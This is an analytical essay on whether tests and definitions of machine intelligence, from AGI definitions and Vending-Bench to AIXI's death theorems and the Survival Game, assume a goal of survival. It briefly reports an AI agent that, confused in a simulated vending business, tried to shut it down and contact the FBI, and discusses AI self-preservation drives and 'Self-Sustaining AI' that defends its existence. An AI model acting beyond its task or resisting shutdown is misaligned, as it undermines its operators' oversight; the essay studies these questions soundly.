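Researchers can choose which abilities to test for general intelligence in a machine without relying on any biological need. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to choose them. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, reasoning, vision and speed, and each contributes up to 10% of the total score.

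None of the ten is survival. The list includes "adaptation" under reasoning, but there it means using feedback on one's answers to work out an unstated rule for sorting things, which is far from the word's biological sense.

Hendrycks and colleagues also define "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. They treat it as a separate kind of system that could arrive before or after AGI. Omohundro, one of the paper's 33 authors, can consistently expect intelligent systems to protect themselves without including self-protection in the definition of intelligence.

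The tester sets the goal here, one question at a time. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that definitions of this type leave out autonomous agency, a system's ability to act on its own initiative. They also don't state whether performing well on request is enough. If it is, a program could score 100% without pursuing anything between questions.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) leaves much more to the test-taker. It consists of simple video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, presses a few keys or clicks on a cell, and must work out what the game is about from the results. The standard prompt gives an AI system the goal of winning but no description of what winning involves. The Foundation says that the player must decide what to aim at from its "own intrinsic drive" and from cues in the game. But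 the designers have already fixed the winning condition, so a player whose own drive led it to spend its time making attractive patterns would score nothing.

Danger affects the score indirectly. To score a level, the Foundation divides the number of actions a fairly good human player needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. If the human took 10 actions and the AI took 100, the AI gets 1%. The Foundation considers the risk of "death" to be part of this count, because a player that takes fewer actions meets fewer hazards.

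This is only partly true, because losing can carry little penalty. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that a player whose attempt ends in "game over" can restart the level with one action. Suppose the human figure for a level is 20 actions. A cautious player who never loses and finishes in 25 actions earns 64%. A reckless player who loses after 8 actions, restarts, and uses what it has learned to finish in 11 more takes 20 actions in total and earns 100%. Dying was an efficient way for this player to gather information, but it would be a terrible way for an animal, which has only one life.

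In official tests of AI systems, however, the Foundation does end a run for slowness, when the player has used five times as many actions on a level as the human median. By that point, a win would be worth only about 4%.

### Money and bankruptcy

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024, *Unsocial Intelligence*). This definition judges success by what people will pay for. It doesn't require a system to keep itself in existence, so a system that did excellent work for a month before its owner replaced it could still count.

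Economic success can come from something other than intelligence, just as a tortoise can survive because of its shell. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone also generates billions without being generally intelligent.

A business can also fail, so an economic test might contain a hidden assumption of survival. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a language model runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders stock by email and sets prices. The run stops early if the model can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The main score is the model's net worth at the end, including unsold stock.

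A model earns nothing just by staying in business. If it did nothing, it could pay the fee for 250 days, but its score would fall by $2 each day. As with the hopper's falls, the bankruptcy rule matters only if the model could still have earned something.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to close its business after wrongly assuming that its orders had arrived and that ten days without a sale would count as failure. It announced the closure, found that it was still being charged the fee, and tried to contact the FBI. The model was badly confused, and Backlund and Petersson present the episode as a breakdown, but closing a business that can't make money is often sensible. If the test had allowed models to close the business, a model that expected only losses would have scored higher by closing than by continuing.

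A measure of survival can miss large differences in performance. In the newer version of Vending-Bench, each model has one simulated year, and its score is its bank balance at the end. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average balances of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Balances that high suggest that both models probably stayed solvent in most or all of their runs. A measure of survival would therefore rate them about the same, even though GPT-6 Sol made over $5,000 more.

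The gap could grow much wider. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with about $15,515, but Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports an estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000. Most of the skill in this test is therefore in earning more once bankruptcy is no longer a danger.

| Test or standard | Who sets the goal | Does staying in the game earn points? | Does leaving it end the scoring? |
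|---|---|---|---|
| Human IQ test | The tester | No | Yes, since a person who walks out answers nothing more |
| Maze with food | The tester, who relies on hunger | No | Yes, if the animal dies or stops taking part |
| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | The tester, question by question | No | Yes, since a system that is off can't answer |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The designers, without telling the player | No, and extra actions lower the score | Not after "game over", since the player can restart |
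| OpenAI's charter | Whoever pays for the work | No | The definition doesn't specify |
| Vending-Bench | The designers, who reward money | No, and each day costs $2 | Yes, after ten days of unpaid fees, but existing wealth counts |

As the last column shows, a subject has to be there to earn points in most of these tests. That doesn't mean the tests assume a goal of survival, since almost any test of skill, such as a piano competition, has the same requirement. A subject has to last until the end of the test, which for an IQ test is about an hour, but doesn't have to care about lasting any longer. Tests that do score survival, such as Zhan and colleagues' Survival Game, are exceptions, and their designers say openly that they are scoring it.

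### The values in a definition

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) identify three other assumptions behind the use of intelligence tests for language models. Evaluators assume that a system should do well at many tasks, that a fixed set of tasks can show how intelligent it is, and that intelligence is a real property that explains its success.

Dhar and colleagues would keep only the assumption about many tasks. They imagine engineers who build robots for sport. One perfects a robot for handball and badminton, but it fails at polo. Another looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and finds that the three sports have incompatible requirements. Dhar and colleagues' own proposal still requires somebody to choose the range of tasks and how to weight them, but none of the tasks has to involve survival.

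Blili-Hamelin and colleagues look for values rather than technical assumptions. They argue that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Health is another example, because calling a person healthy means describing her body and also saying that it is in a good state. Similarly, people who define intelligence have to decide which kinds of behaviour are good, and their answer depends on what they care about.

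Some of their examples are convincing. OpenAI's definition favours paid work over unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children. Definitions that leave out physical tasks treat mental skills as more important than bodily ones. By contrast, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test that requires physical skill, in which a machine must go into an ordinary American home and make coffee.

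Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also say that Legg and Hutter, among others, make a value judgment when they treat intelligence as only a means to whatever goals an agent has. An alternative definition could include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that the usual view encourages people to build machines that serve their designers' goals and can't question those goals. If this is right, a measure that names no goal still takes a side on whether choosing goals well is part of intelligence.

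The argument is less convincing if it means that all choices are equally good. We can call a thief clever without approving of theft, so calling someone intelligent mainly evaluates how well they think, and people with very different politics can often agree about that. A tester's interests may also decide what to measure without affecting the result. For example, people time sprints because they care about who is fastest, but that interest doesn't change the times.

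Survival is not among the values they find. Their summary lists eight points on which definitions differ, including whether intelligence requires a body, whether tests should involve other agents and how general a system must be. Some definitions may still include survival, since they say the list covers only some of the differences, and most of the definitions they discuss were written with machines in mind. The point on the list closest to survival is whether intelligence includes choosing one's own goals. Such an agent might choose to survive, but it might also decide that something else mattered more.

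Bruiger could welcome the general argument, because if all definitions express values, his is no worse than OpenAI's for doing so. But then he has to defend survival as a good thing to look for, and it isn't enough to say that everyone already assumes it. The defence is harder in the case of machines, because he would rather people built tools than machines that pursue their own existence. A high score on his measure would therefore be a reason for him not to build the machine.

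## Whether a goal-neutral formula still favours staying alive

Legg and Hutter's formula specifies no goal, but it might still favour agents that stay alive, depending on what reward an agent receives after it dies. If a tester stops counting reward at death, the agent in effect receives zero for every remaining step. Whether zero is a bad score depends on the rewards available to living agents.

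### Death as silence

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study this problem for AIXI and some related agents. They start from the fact that the probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next observations may add up to less than one. Mathematicians call such an assignment of probabilities a semimeasure. The shortfall arises because AIXI considers every program that might be producing its observations, including some that get stuck and never produce another observation. No general method can pick out these programs in advance, so AIXI can't exclude them.

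Suppose an agent is crossing a road, and its model of the world gives a probability of 0.6 to seeing a shop next and 0.3 to seeing a park. The remaining 0.1 doesn't belong to any observation. Martin and colleagues interpret this shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. They use "percept" for an observation together with its reward. If h is the history so far and a is the action the agent has just taken, the probability of death is

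L = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

where ν is the semimeasure and the sum runs over every possible percept e.

The absence of a percept counts as death because an agent in this framework is only a rule for turning a history that ends in a percept into an action. Without a new percept, the rule has no input and the agent never acts again. This definition can represent any series of risks, such as 1% today and 5% tomorrow, because each series matches some semimeasure.

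A more familiar model of death is a death state, in which the agent receives the same percept for ever, whatever it does. The reward in that percept determines how bad dying is, and the observation makes no difference. Theorem 5 shows that the two definitions lead to the same behaviour if the reward in the death state is zero.

An agent that uses semimeasures acts as if death had a reward of 0, although nobody specified that value. To prove this, Martin and colleagues take an environment that may stop sending percepts and build a second one that instead sends a special death percept, with a reward of 0, and repeats it for ever. The two environments are otherwise identical, so as long as the agent is alive, every history has the same probability and the same rewards in both. The death percepts add nothing to the expected reward, so any given way of behaving has the same expected reward in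 both environments.

### Where zero lies

Two theorems follow about AIμ, an agent that knows exactly how its environment works and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Both hold if at least one action is worth something other than zero. By Theorem 7, if no reward is negative, AIμ never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death, because that action is worth zero and some other action is worth more. By Theorem 8, if all rewards are negative, AIμ takes a fatal action whenever it can, because every other action is worth less than zero.

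Shifting the rewards can make the same agent switch between staying alive and choosing an action that kills it. For example, an agent with five steps can either stay where it is and receive a reward of 0.4 per step, or take an action that gives it 0.9 once and then kills it. The tester first subtracts 1 from every reward the agent receives while alive, then also subtracts 1 from the zeros it receives when dead.

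| Rewards | Total for staying | Total for the fatal action | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first given | 2.0 | 0.9 | Staying |
| 1 subtracted from each reward while alive | −3.0 | −0.1 | The fatal action |
| 1 also subtracted at each step in the death state | −3.0 | −4.1 | Staying |

Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change which choice is better. Staying scores 1.1 more than dying in both the first and last rows. In the middle row, an agent that stays loses 5 points and an agent that dies loses only 1, because the reward after death is still zero.

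The fatal action can become better even while the other choice still earns a positive reward at every step. If the tester subtracts 0.275 instead of 1, both choices total 0.625, and subtracting any more makes the fatal action better.

Theorem 7 doesn't cover the fatal action in this example, because that action gives a reward before the agent dies. If staying gave only 0.1 a step, the agent would take the fatal action even with the original scale, for a total of 0.9 instead of 0.5. Rewards that are never negative keep an agent from choosing to die for no reward, but it will still choose to die if that brings a larger total reward than staying alive.

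Martin and colleagues describe the range of rewards as a setting for an agent's drive to protect itself. They tentatively suggest using it as a safety device, so that an AI with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further, though they admit that a suicidal agent would bring other risks. The setting doesn't affect AIμ's skill, because AIμ has the same information and plans equally well with either range. A measure that scored survival would therefore rank the same planner very high or very low depending on the range.

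Freire and colleagues trace the bias in their imitation-learning programs to the same zero, because many such programs wrongly value the end of a run at zero. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. An expert reaches a goal in two moves, and a program gets about 0.3 for copying the first move, 0.477 for copying the second and nothing for going back. If later rewards shrink by 1% a step, the expert's route earns about 0.77. A program that goes back once and repeats the first move before finishing earns more, about 1.06.

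Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by having the program learn a reward for the state after the end, instead of assuming it is zero. Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the value of the final state as a number that experimenters can tune. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes shifting rewards by a constant to help a program learn, but warns that the shift can't apply to final states and may wrongly push the program towards or away from them. In all this work, assigning zero at the end is a convention that an engineer can change.

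### What this means for universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter require every reward to lie between 0 and 1 and the total to be at most 1. The probabilities in their environments add up to one, so the environments never stop producing observations and rewards, and death can be represented only as a state. If that state gives no reward, no other future can score lower, because rewards are never negative. This is an inference from the two papers together, since neither draws this conclusion about the measure. It matters for current work because *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses the measure.

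But an agent that lives forever without earning anything scores the same as a dead one. The formula therefore gives no points just for being alive, unlike the hopping robot tests. It only ensures that extra time alive never lowers a score.

One could argue that this guarantee amounts to a goal of survival, because it prevents a tester from treating any life as worse than death. Suppose an automatic pump leaks chemicals into a river whenever it runs, and its owners want it to shut itself down for good when it detects the leak. They consider every hour it runs harmful, but the tester can't give the pump a negative reward for those hours.

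The tester can get the same result by rewarding the pump for each hour it is off. Legg and Hutter's definition allows rewards after death, as long as the total stays within 1. Survival has an advantage only when the formula's ban on negative rewards is combined with a tester's choice to give no reward after death.

The sum over all computable environments includes some where the death state gives high rewards and others where it gives none. A state that always gives zero reward is probably a little simpler to program than one whose rewards must keep shrinking to stay within the limit on total reward, so environments where death gives no reward may get slightly more weight. But the choice of reference machine could easily reverse such a small difference.

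Even if every death state gave zero reward, the formula would not contain a goal of survival. An agent that scores well on Legg and Hutter's measure would accept a fatal action for a large enough reward, which an agent that valued survival above everything else would never do. The zero reward for death is better described as a convention that sometimes favours staying alive.

### Adding punishments

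The obvious way to remove this advantage is to allow negative rewards. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, let rewards run from −1 to 1, though they did so to widen the range of environments rather than to deal with death. They give every environment a mirror image in which rewards become equally large punishments, and vice versa.

They then choose a reference machine on which every program begins with a marker that determines whether to reverse the rewards. An environment and its mirror image therefore have the same K, and so the same weight. If an agent is changed to treat rewards as punishments and vice versa, its new score is exactly the negative of its old one. An agent that ignores rewards scores 0, because any reward it gains by luck in one environment is lost in the mirror image.

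To see how this affects survival, suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.1 for each step it spends in a room, for up to five steps. The room has a door that leads to death, after which the agent gets no reward. In the mirror image, the reward for each step in the room is -0.1.

| Agent | Room that pays | Room that charges | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stays | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Leaves at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
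| Stays for one step, then leaves if that step cost it something | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

If only the first room existed, an agent that always stays would do as well as one that checks. With both rooms, an agent that always stays does no better than one that always leaves, and the agent that can tell when staying is worthwhile scores highest. This seems right for a measure meant to specify no goal.

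Survival can still be useful when rewards are symmetric. The third agent had to live through one step to find out which room it was in, and an agent must be alive to act on what it learns. But as in Turner and colleagues' worlds, this advantage comes from what a living agent can do, not from where the tester set zero on the reward scale.

The repair has some drawbacks. Alexander and Hutter have to exclude environments whose total reward never settles, such as one that alternates between +1 and −1 for ever. Scores can also be negative, which may seem odd for intelligence. Someone who gets every question wrong on a long true-false test probably knows the answers, so Alexander and Hutter suggest that one could ignore the minus sign. They consider both versions valid. The version with the sign measures performance, and the other measures how consistently an agent can push its rewards to either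 extreme. Without the sign, an agent that after one step left the room with positive rewards but stayed in the room with negative ones would count as just as intelligent as the third agent in the table, since its sum is −0.4.

### Silence as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question whether the missing probability means death. A program that stops making predictions may be a faulty model of a world that continues. They know of no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying.

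They suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next. An agent that doesn't know the probabilities then needs a rule for choosing, and they examine one that assumes the worst possible continuation. If the lowest reward is 0, the worst continuation is zero reward for ever, so the agent behaves exactly as if it would die. With other rewards, the ignorance and death interpretations can lead to different choices.

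Their example is a "perilous" environment with two actions. The first action always gives a reward of 1. The second gives a reward of 2, but each time it is taken there is a 50% chance that the run stops before the reward is given. The first reward in a run counts for half its value, the second for a quarter, and so on.

| How the agent treats a stop | Value of always choosing the first action | Value of always choosing the second |
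|---|---|---|
| As death, which pays 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| As ignorance, assuming the lowest reward, 1, at every later step | 1 | 4/3 |
| As something to leave out, sharing its probability among the other predictions | 1 | 2 |

Wyeth and Hutter calculate the first row and note that the second action is worth more than 2/3 under the worst-case rule. The other figures follow from their definitions. Only an agent that treats the stop as death prefers the safe action, so its caution depends on an optional interpretation of the missing probability.

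The worst-case rule favours carrying on more consistently than the fixed zero does, because it makes a stop as bad as the worst possible life on any reward scale. If all rewards lie between −1 and 0, for example, an agent that follows the rule expects −1 at every step after a stop, so it has no reason to seek one. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify such pessimism.

### Agents that have never died

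AIμ knows the risks it faces, but AIXI has to learn them, and it can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that in a safe environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step correctly falls towards zero. Theorems 10 and 11 show that the estimate also falls towards zero in a dangerous environment, whatever the true risk.

Suppose AIXI is comparing two hypotheses. In the dangerous world, each step has a 10% chance of killing it. The safe world is the same except that nothing kills it. Surviving a step is 0.9 times as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one, so each step AIXI survives multiplies the odds in favour of danger by 0.9. If it starts with equal confidence in both, it will give the dangerous world a probability of about 11% after surviving 20 steps. Even if it starts 99% sure of danger, that probability will fall to about 0.3% after 100 steps.

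Theorem 10 shows that these odds never rise, because the only event that could raise them is AIXI's death, and AIXI isn't there afterwards to take it into account. Theorem 11 shows that AIXI's estimate of the danger, for the actions it actually takes, goes to zero in the long run.

This confidence is reasonable. If 1,000 such agents start in each world, all 1,000 in the safe world and about 122 in the dangerous one will still be running after 20 steps. About 11% of the survivors are in the dangerous world, which matches the probability each survivor gives to being there. But each of those 122 still faces a 10% chance of dying at the next step.

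AIXI also doesn't have to conclude that nothing could kill it, because it becomes sure of its safety only by taking risks and surviving them. In another example, one action is safe and the other takes the agent over a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it gets no evidence about what jumping would do and may go on believing that the fall would kill it.

A tester who looks only at agents that are still running can make a worse mistake than AIXI does. Suppose a cautious agent earns 0.6 points per step with no risk of dying, while a reckless one earns 1 point per step but has a 10% chance of dying before each reward. After 20 steps, the cautious agent has 12 points and any reckless agent still running has 20. But most of the reckless agents have died, and the average total across all of them, dead or running, is about 7.9.

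Legg and Hutter's formula would rank the cautious agent higher in this environment, once the rewards were scaled to fit the formula's limit, because the formula averages over every way a run could go, including those that end early. A practical test loses this advantage if the tester throws out runs that crashed, or tests only machines that have lasted long enough to be available. The tester can fix this by counting every agent that started. Extra points for survival wouldn't help, because every agent in the sample would get them.

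## Whether survival can be written down as a test

The simplest way to write down a goal of survival is to give an agent one value while it is alive and another once it is dead. Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, argue that an agent can learn almost nothing from this. If it gets 1 point for every step it is alive, it gets the same point for walking towards a cliff as for walking away from it. The score doesn't drop until the agent goes over the edge, and the agent, like AIXI, can't learn from its own death. Potapov and colleagues therefore think only the evolution of many agents could optimise such a value.

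Animals also have signals that change before they die. Pain usually means that death is getting nearer, and pleasure that it is getting further away. Curiosity helps an animal learn things that may save it later. Potapov and colleagues call these signals survival heuristics. But an agent that tries to maximise a score based on them is no longer trying to survive. Suppose it loses a point for each unit of pain. It would lose 50 points at once if it pulled out an infected tooth. If it left the tooth alone, it would lose 1 point a day and die after 30 days, having lost only 30 points, so it would score higher by dying. People can overcome the pain because they also fear death in the abstract, but Potapov and colleagues think that nobody can specify survival precisely as a value outside the agent's own intelligence.

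This is mainly a problem for someone who is training an agent. A tester can watch a hundred agents and count how many are alive at the end, whether or not the agents learned anything from the score. *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents* (2026) uses survival to breed simulated agents controlled by neural networks. Each agent goes through 20 trials, and those that survive best become the parents of new ones. No agent has to learn from its own death, because the breeding program discards the failures. About 5% of the program's more than 2,000 runs produced an agent that survived every trial.

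### Individuals, periods and dangers

Before counting survivors, a tester has to decide what counts as the same individual, how long to watch it and which dangers to include. The concept of survival doesn't determine how long to watch, and that choice alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose one animal has a 1% chance of dying every day, while another has a 10% chance of dying on the first day and is safe after that. The first animal is more likely to be alive after one day (99% against 90%) but less likely after 30 days (74% against 90%).

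The tester also has to combine results from different dangers. *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents* uses the formula

F = 0.9 × min(f) + 0.1 × mean(f)

where f is the share of a trial that an agent survives. An agent that survives 19 trials completely and half of the twentieth scores about 0.55. An agent that dies 60% of the way through every trial scores 0.60, so it ranks higher although it never survives a whole trial. With a plain average, the first agent would score 0.975 and the second would still score 0.60. The formula emphasises the worst case, which makes sense for a designer who wants agents to cope with anything. A designer who cared more about the usual case could just as reasonably use the average.

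### Frosini's observer

Frosini's cellular automaton uses an observer, defined as a pair of functions, to determine what counts as the same individual. At each step, one function takes the state of the whole grid and returns a description of the thing being followed, and the other returns a description of its surroundings. Each function has a finite list of possible descriptions, because real observers have limited memory, and the first function's list includes a zero that means "absent". An entity is an unbroken run of steps in which the first function returns descriptions other than zero. Its environment is the series of descriptions of its surroundings over those steps, and its intelligence is the length of the run minus one.

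The result therefore depends on the observer. An observer that recognises only caterpillars records a death when a caterpillar turns into a butterfly. One that recognises both records a longer life, and so a higher intelligence, from the same events. Frosini accepts this consequence because he holds that intelligence is a relation between an entity and an observer, and that speaking of intelligence outside that context makes no sense.

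He also considers the objection that a sequoia outlives a man. He replies that the tester should choose a model in which the dangers are ones a human would consider problems. For example, if the man and the tree competed directly for survival, the man could easily destroy the tree. He gives a similar answer about a pendulum that never stops swinging. A human observer can imagine stopping or breaking it, so the right model is the observer's own brain, where the pendulum doesn't last long.

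These replies produce the expected rankings only because the tester picks dangers that suit those rankings. The sequoia would win a contest to survive a thousand winters outdoors. To know that the fight is a better test of intelligence than the winters, a tester needs some idea of intelligence that doesn't come from survival.

Frosini says that a convincing criticism would need an example of intelligence that nobody can reduce to an ability to survive. Such an example would be hard to find, because a tester can call any score a length of life, as Frosini does with solved puzzles. But a tester can do the same with skills that have little to do with intelligence, such as holding one's breath, so this relabeling gives no reason to think that intelligence is survival.

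### Why lasting things look contradictory

Frosini uses the model to prove a theorem about contradiction. An entity is contradictory for an observer if the observer sees the same descriptions of the entity and its surroundings at two different times, but the entity does something different next. A person who gives different answers to the same question on two days is contradictory, unless the observer can see what changed. According to the theorem, an entity must be contradictory if its intelligence is greater than the number of possible pairs of descriptions, one of the entity and one of its surroundings. The theorem assumes that the entity doesn't last for ever, and that the current pair always determines the next description of the surroundings.

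In a small example of the proof, an observer has four descriptions for a robot (searching, feeding, resting and absent) and two for its surroundings (day and night), which makes eight pairs. A robot with an intelligence above 8 exists for at least ten steps. While it exists, "absent" is ruled out, which leaves six pairs, so at least one of them occurs twice. If every pair always led to the same next pair, the robot would repeat the same cycle for ever. But the robot eventually ceases to exist, so the same pair must have led to different results at different times. The surroundings are predictable, so the difference must lie in the robot.

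In Frosini's summary, any sufficiently intelligent entity must be contradictory. He has in mind an entity that adapts in ways too subtle for the observer to follow. But the definition of "contradictory" also counts ceasing to exist as doing something different. A clock that alternates between tick and tock for 1,000 steps and then breaks has an intelligence of 999, and it is contradictory because a tick followed every tock except the last. Frosini could reply that a human observer would model the clock differently, but the theorem applies to any observer, including one that knows only "tick", "tock" and "absent".

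Frosini supports the theorem with three computer experiments. In one, a card game, a player predicts every rise and fall in a shuffled deck before seeing any of the cards. Frosini counted the possible orders of the deck in which each fixed prediction would win. With ten cards, the best prediction wins in 50,521 of 3,628,800 orders, or about 1.4%, and with twelve cards it wins in about 0.6%. A player who wins in more orders than this must have changed predictions at some point, which counts as contradictory because the observer sees no relevant difference between the games. Changing predictions doesn't necessarily help, since a player who changes them at random will on average do no better than one who always uses the best prediction.

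In another experiment, 1,000 players each meet the same 20 people and either co-operate or don't. Two co-operators get 2 points each and two non-co-operators get nothing. In a mixed meeting, the co-operator loses a point and the other gains one. About half the players keep the same attitude throughout, and the rest switch at random. In all 100 repetitions, the top scorer had switched. This is probably because, in any one repetition, all the constant co-operators get the same total, and so do all the constant non-co-operators. The switchers get many different totals, so the luckiest of them comes first and the unluckiest probably comes last.

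The last experiment simulates a week of trading in a share whose price each day depends on its price the day before. Traders in one group of 100 choose their trades at random but must repeat the same trade whenever the price is the same. Traders in a second group of 100 can make a new random choice every day. The richest trader came from the second group in 29 of 50 tests, and the other 21 were ties. The comparison again covers only the best performers, which tends to favour the group with more varied behaviour. None of the experiments measures how long anything lasts, so they test survival only if winning counts as surviving.

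### A survival game in which nobody has to die

In the Survival Game of Zhan and colleagues, a species of N members survives if X, the number who fail before one succeeds, is less than N. For other tasks, researchers could disagree about how many attempts to allow, so Zhan and colleagues drop N. The subject keeps trying until it succeeds, and its score is X, the number of failures.

Without N, the score no longer measures survival. A species with a billion members can fail 1,000 times and survive, while a species with 50 members dies out if it needs 60 attempts. Yet the smaller species fails only 50 times, so it could count as more intelligent. Natural selection favours large populations as well as good answers, but the Survival Game scores only the answers. It also counts every failure equally, whereas in nature one mistake with a poisonous mushroom can matter more than a hundred with a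 bitter one.

This leaves a trial-and-error test that suits any task with a recognisable right answer. Zhan and colleagues used it on AI systems that score every possible answer. They ranked the answers by score and counted how many wrong ones came above the right one. If a program given a handwritten 7 ranks 1 first, 9 second and 7 third, that counts as two failures.

Zhan and colleagues then sort systems into three levels by the mean of the failure count and its variance, which measures how widely the counts scatter around the mean. At the Limited Level both are infinite, at the Capable Level only the mean is finite, and at the Autonomous Level both are finite. No real count is infinite, so they treat a count as infinite if it comes close to the number of failures involved in trying every possibility, as when a monkey types at random until it produces Shakespeare's works.

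The mean number of failures can be infinite even if most counts are small. Suppose the chance of at least x failures is x^(−α), so a larger α makes long runs of failure rarer. The mean is finite only if α is greater than 1, and the variance only if α is greater than 2.

| α | Chance of at least 10 failures | Chance of at least 100 failures | Mean | Variance | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 10% | Infinite | Infinite | Limited |
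| 1.5 | 3% | 0.1% | 2.6 | Infinite | Capable |
| 2.5 | 0.3% | 0.001% | 1.3 | 2.1 | Autonomous |

With an α of 0.5, a tester who gives up on each question after 10,000 failures will find an average of about 200 failures per question. If the limit is a million, the average will be about 2,000, and it keeps growing as the limit rises. Zhan and colleagues apply their exponent to the chance of exactly x failures, which makes it larger than α by one, so their thresholds are 2 and 3 instead of 1 and 2.

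In practice, Zhan and colleagues judge the level by how steeply the failure counts tail off. This can give odd results when there are few possible answers. A program that recognises handwritten digits can't fail more than nine times, so the mean and variance of its failure count are always finite, but they still put the simplest of their digit programs at the Limited Level. Some of the exponents they report for recommendations and multiple-choice questions are below 1, which would be impossible if the counts had no upper limit, because the probabilities would add up to more than 100%. The levels are better read as descriptions of how steeply the counts tail off than as claims that the mean or variance is infinite.

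### What the systems scored

| Task | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | A wrong digit above the right one | From Limited to nearly Autonomous, depending on the program |
| Finding an image that fits a description | A wrong image above the right one | Limited |
| Finding a document | A wrong document above the right one | Limited, though close to Capable on the easiest set |
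| Recommending films, books or products | Another item above the one the user chose | Limited, and far from Capable |
| Writing simple programs | A word above the next word of a person's answer | Mostly Limited, approaching Capable |
| Solving competition mathematics | A word above the next word of a person's solution | Approaching Capable |
| Solving school arithmetic problems | A wrong answer above the right number | Limited, and far from Capable |
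| General writing | A word above the next word a person wrote | Limited |

The language tasks test whether a model can find the word a person wrote, rather than any good answer. If the person wrote "The cat sat on the rug" and the model ranks "mat" and "sofa" above "rug", that counts as two failures, although either word would make a good sentence. Zhan and colleagues assume that the number of failures before reaching one particular answer is proportional to the number before reaching any correct answer, but they say they have not yet verified this.

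The models did worse on school arithmetic than on competition problems, and Zhan and colleagues conclude that they can hardly add and subtract. But a written solution to a competition problem contains many words that are easy to predict, while the answer to an arithmetic problem is usually just a number. The levels also depend on the worst cases. A model could be right first time on 95% of the problems and still be at the Limited Level if it ranked the right answer very low on the other 5%. The levels are therefore useful where rare errors are dangerous, as in self-driving cars, which Zhan and colleagues mention, but they don't measure how often a model gets its sums right.

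### The projection to 10²⁶ parameters

Zhan and colleagues tested a family of language models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, and found that larger models had steeper slopes. They plotted the exponent against the number of parameters, both on logarithmic scales, and got roughly a straight line, which they extended to an exponent of 3, where the Autonomous Level begins. The line reaches this level at about 10¹⁸ parameters for mathematics, law and coding, about 10²¹ for answering factual questions and writing medical or academic papers, and about 10²⁶ for predicting text from across the internet. Just loading a model with about 10²⁶ parameters would take 5 × 10¹⁵ of the H100 chips used in AI. If chip performance doubled every 18 months, it would take about 70 years for hardware to support a model of that size.

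The largest model they tested in this family was 144 times the size of the smallest, and the projection extends the line by a further factor of more than 10¹⁵. Small errors in the slope therefore greatly change the projected size. For example, a model with 10¹¹ parameters and an exponent of 1.5 has to double its exponent to reach 3. If each tenfold increase in size raises the exponent by 4.7%, that takes about 10²⁶ parameters. If each raises it by 6%, it takes about 10²³, or roughly a thousandth as many.

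Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that in several tasks the points for the largest models bend below the line, which would make the requirement even larger. They hope better training will correct this. They also found that newer models tend to do better than older ones, so performance doesn't depend on size alone.

AI systems have become much better at mathematics and coding since the paper appeared in early 2025. Zhan and colleagues put the hardware limit at that time at about 10¹² parameters and expected it to take 30 years to reach 10¹⁸. If they are right, none of these systems can have come near 10¹⁸ parameters. These improvements don't directly refute the projection, because a system can solve a problem in its own words but still do badly at the Survival Game if it gives a person's words a low rank. But the projected size is a poor guide to when AI systems will be able to do useful mathematics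 or write useful programs.

The figure of 10²⁶ is even harder to interpret, because it concerns predicting the next word of other people's writing, and failing at that has little to do with intelligence or survival. A person would often fail many times too, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that people may not reach the Autonomous Level at every task.

### What a description of a task leaves out

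The Survival Game needs a list of possible answers and a way to recognise the right one. Bruiger doubts that anyone can capture what organisms do this way. A programmer has to describe an animal's behaviour before reproducing it, and the program may match that description perfectly even if the description doesn't match the animal. For this reason, he says, the "general" intelligence that AI researchers aim for covers only behaviour that people can formalise.

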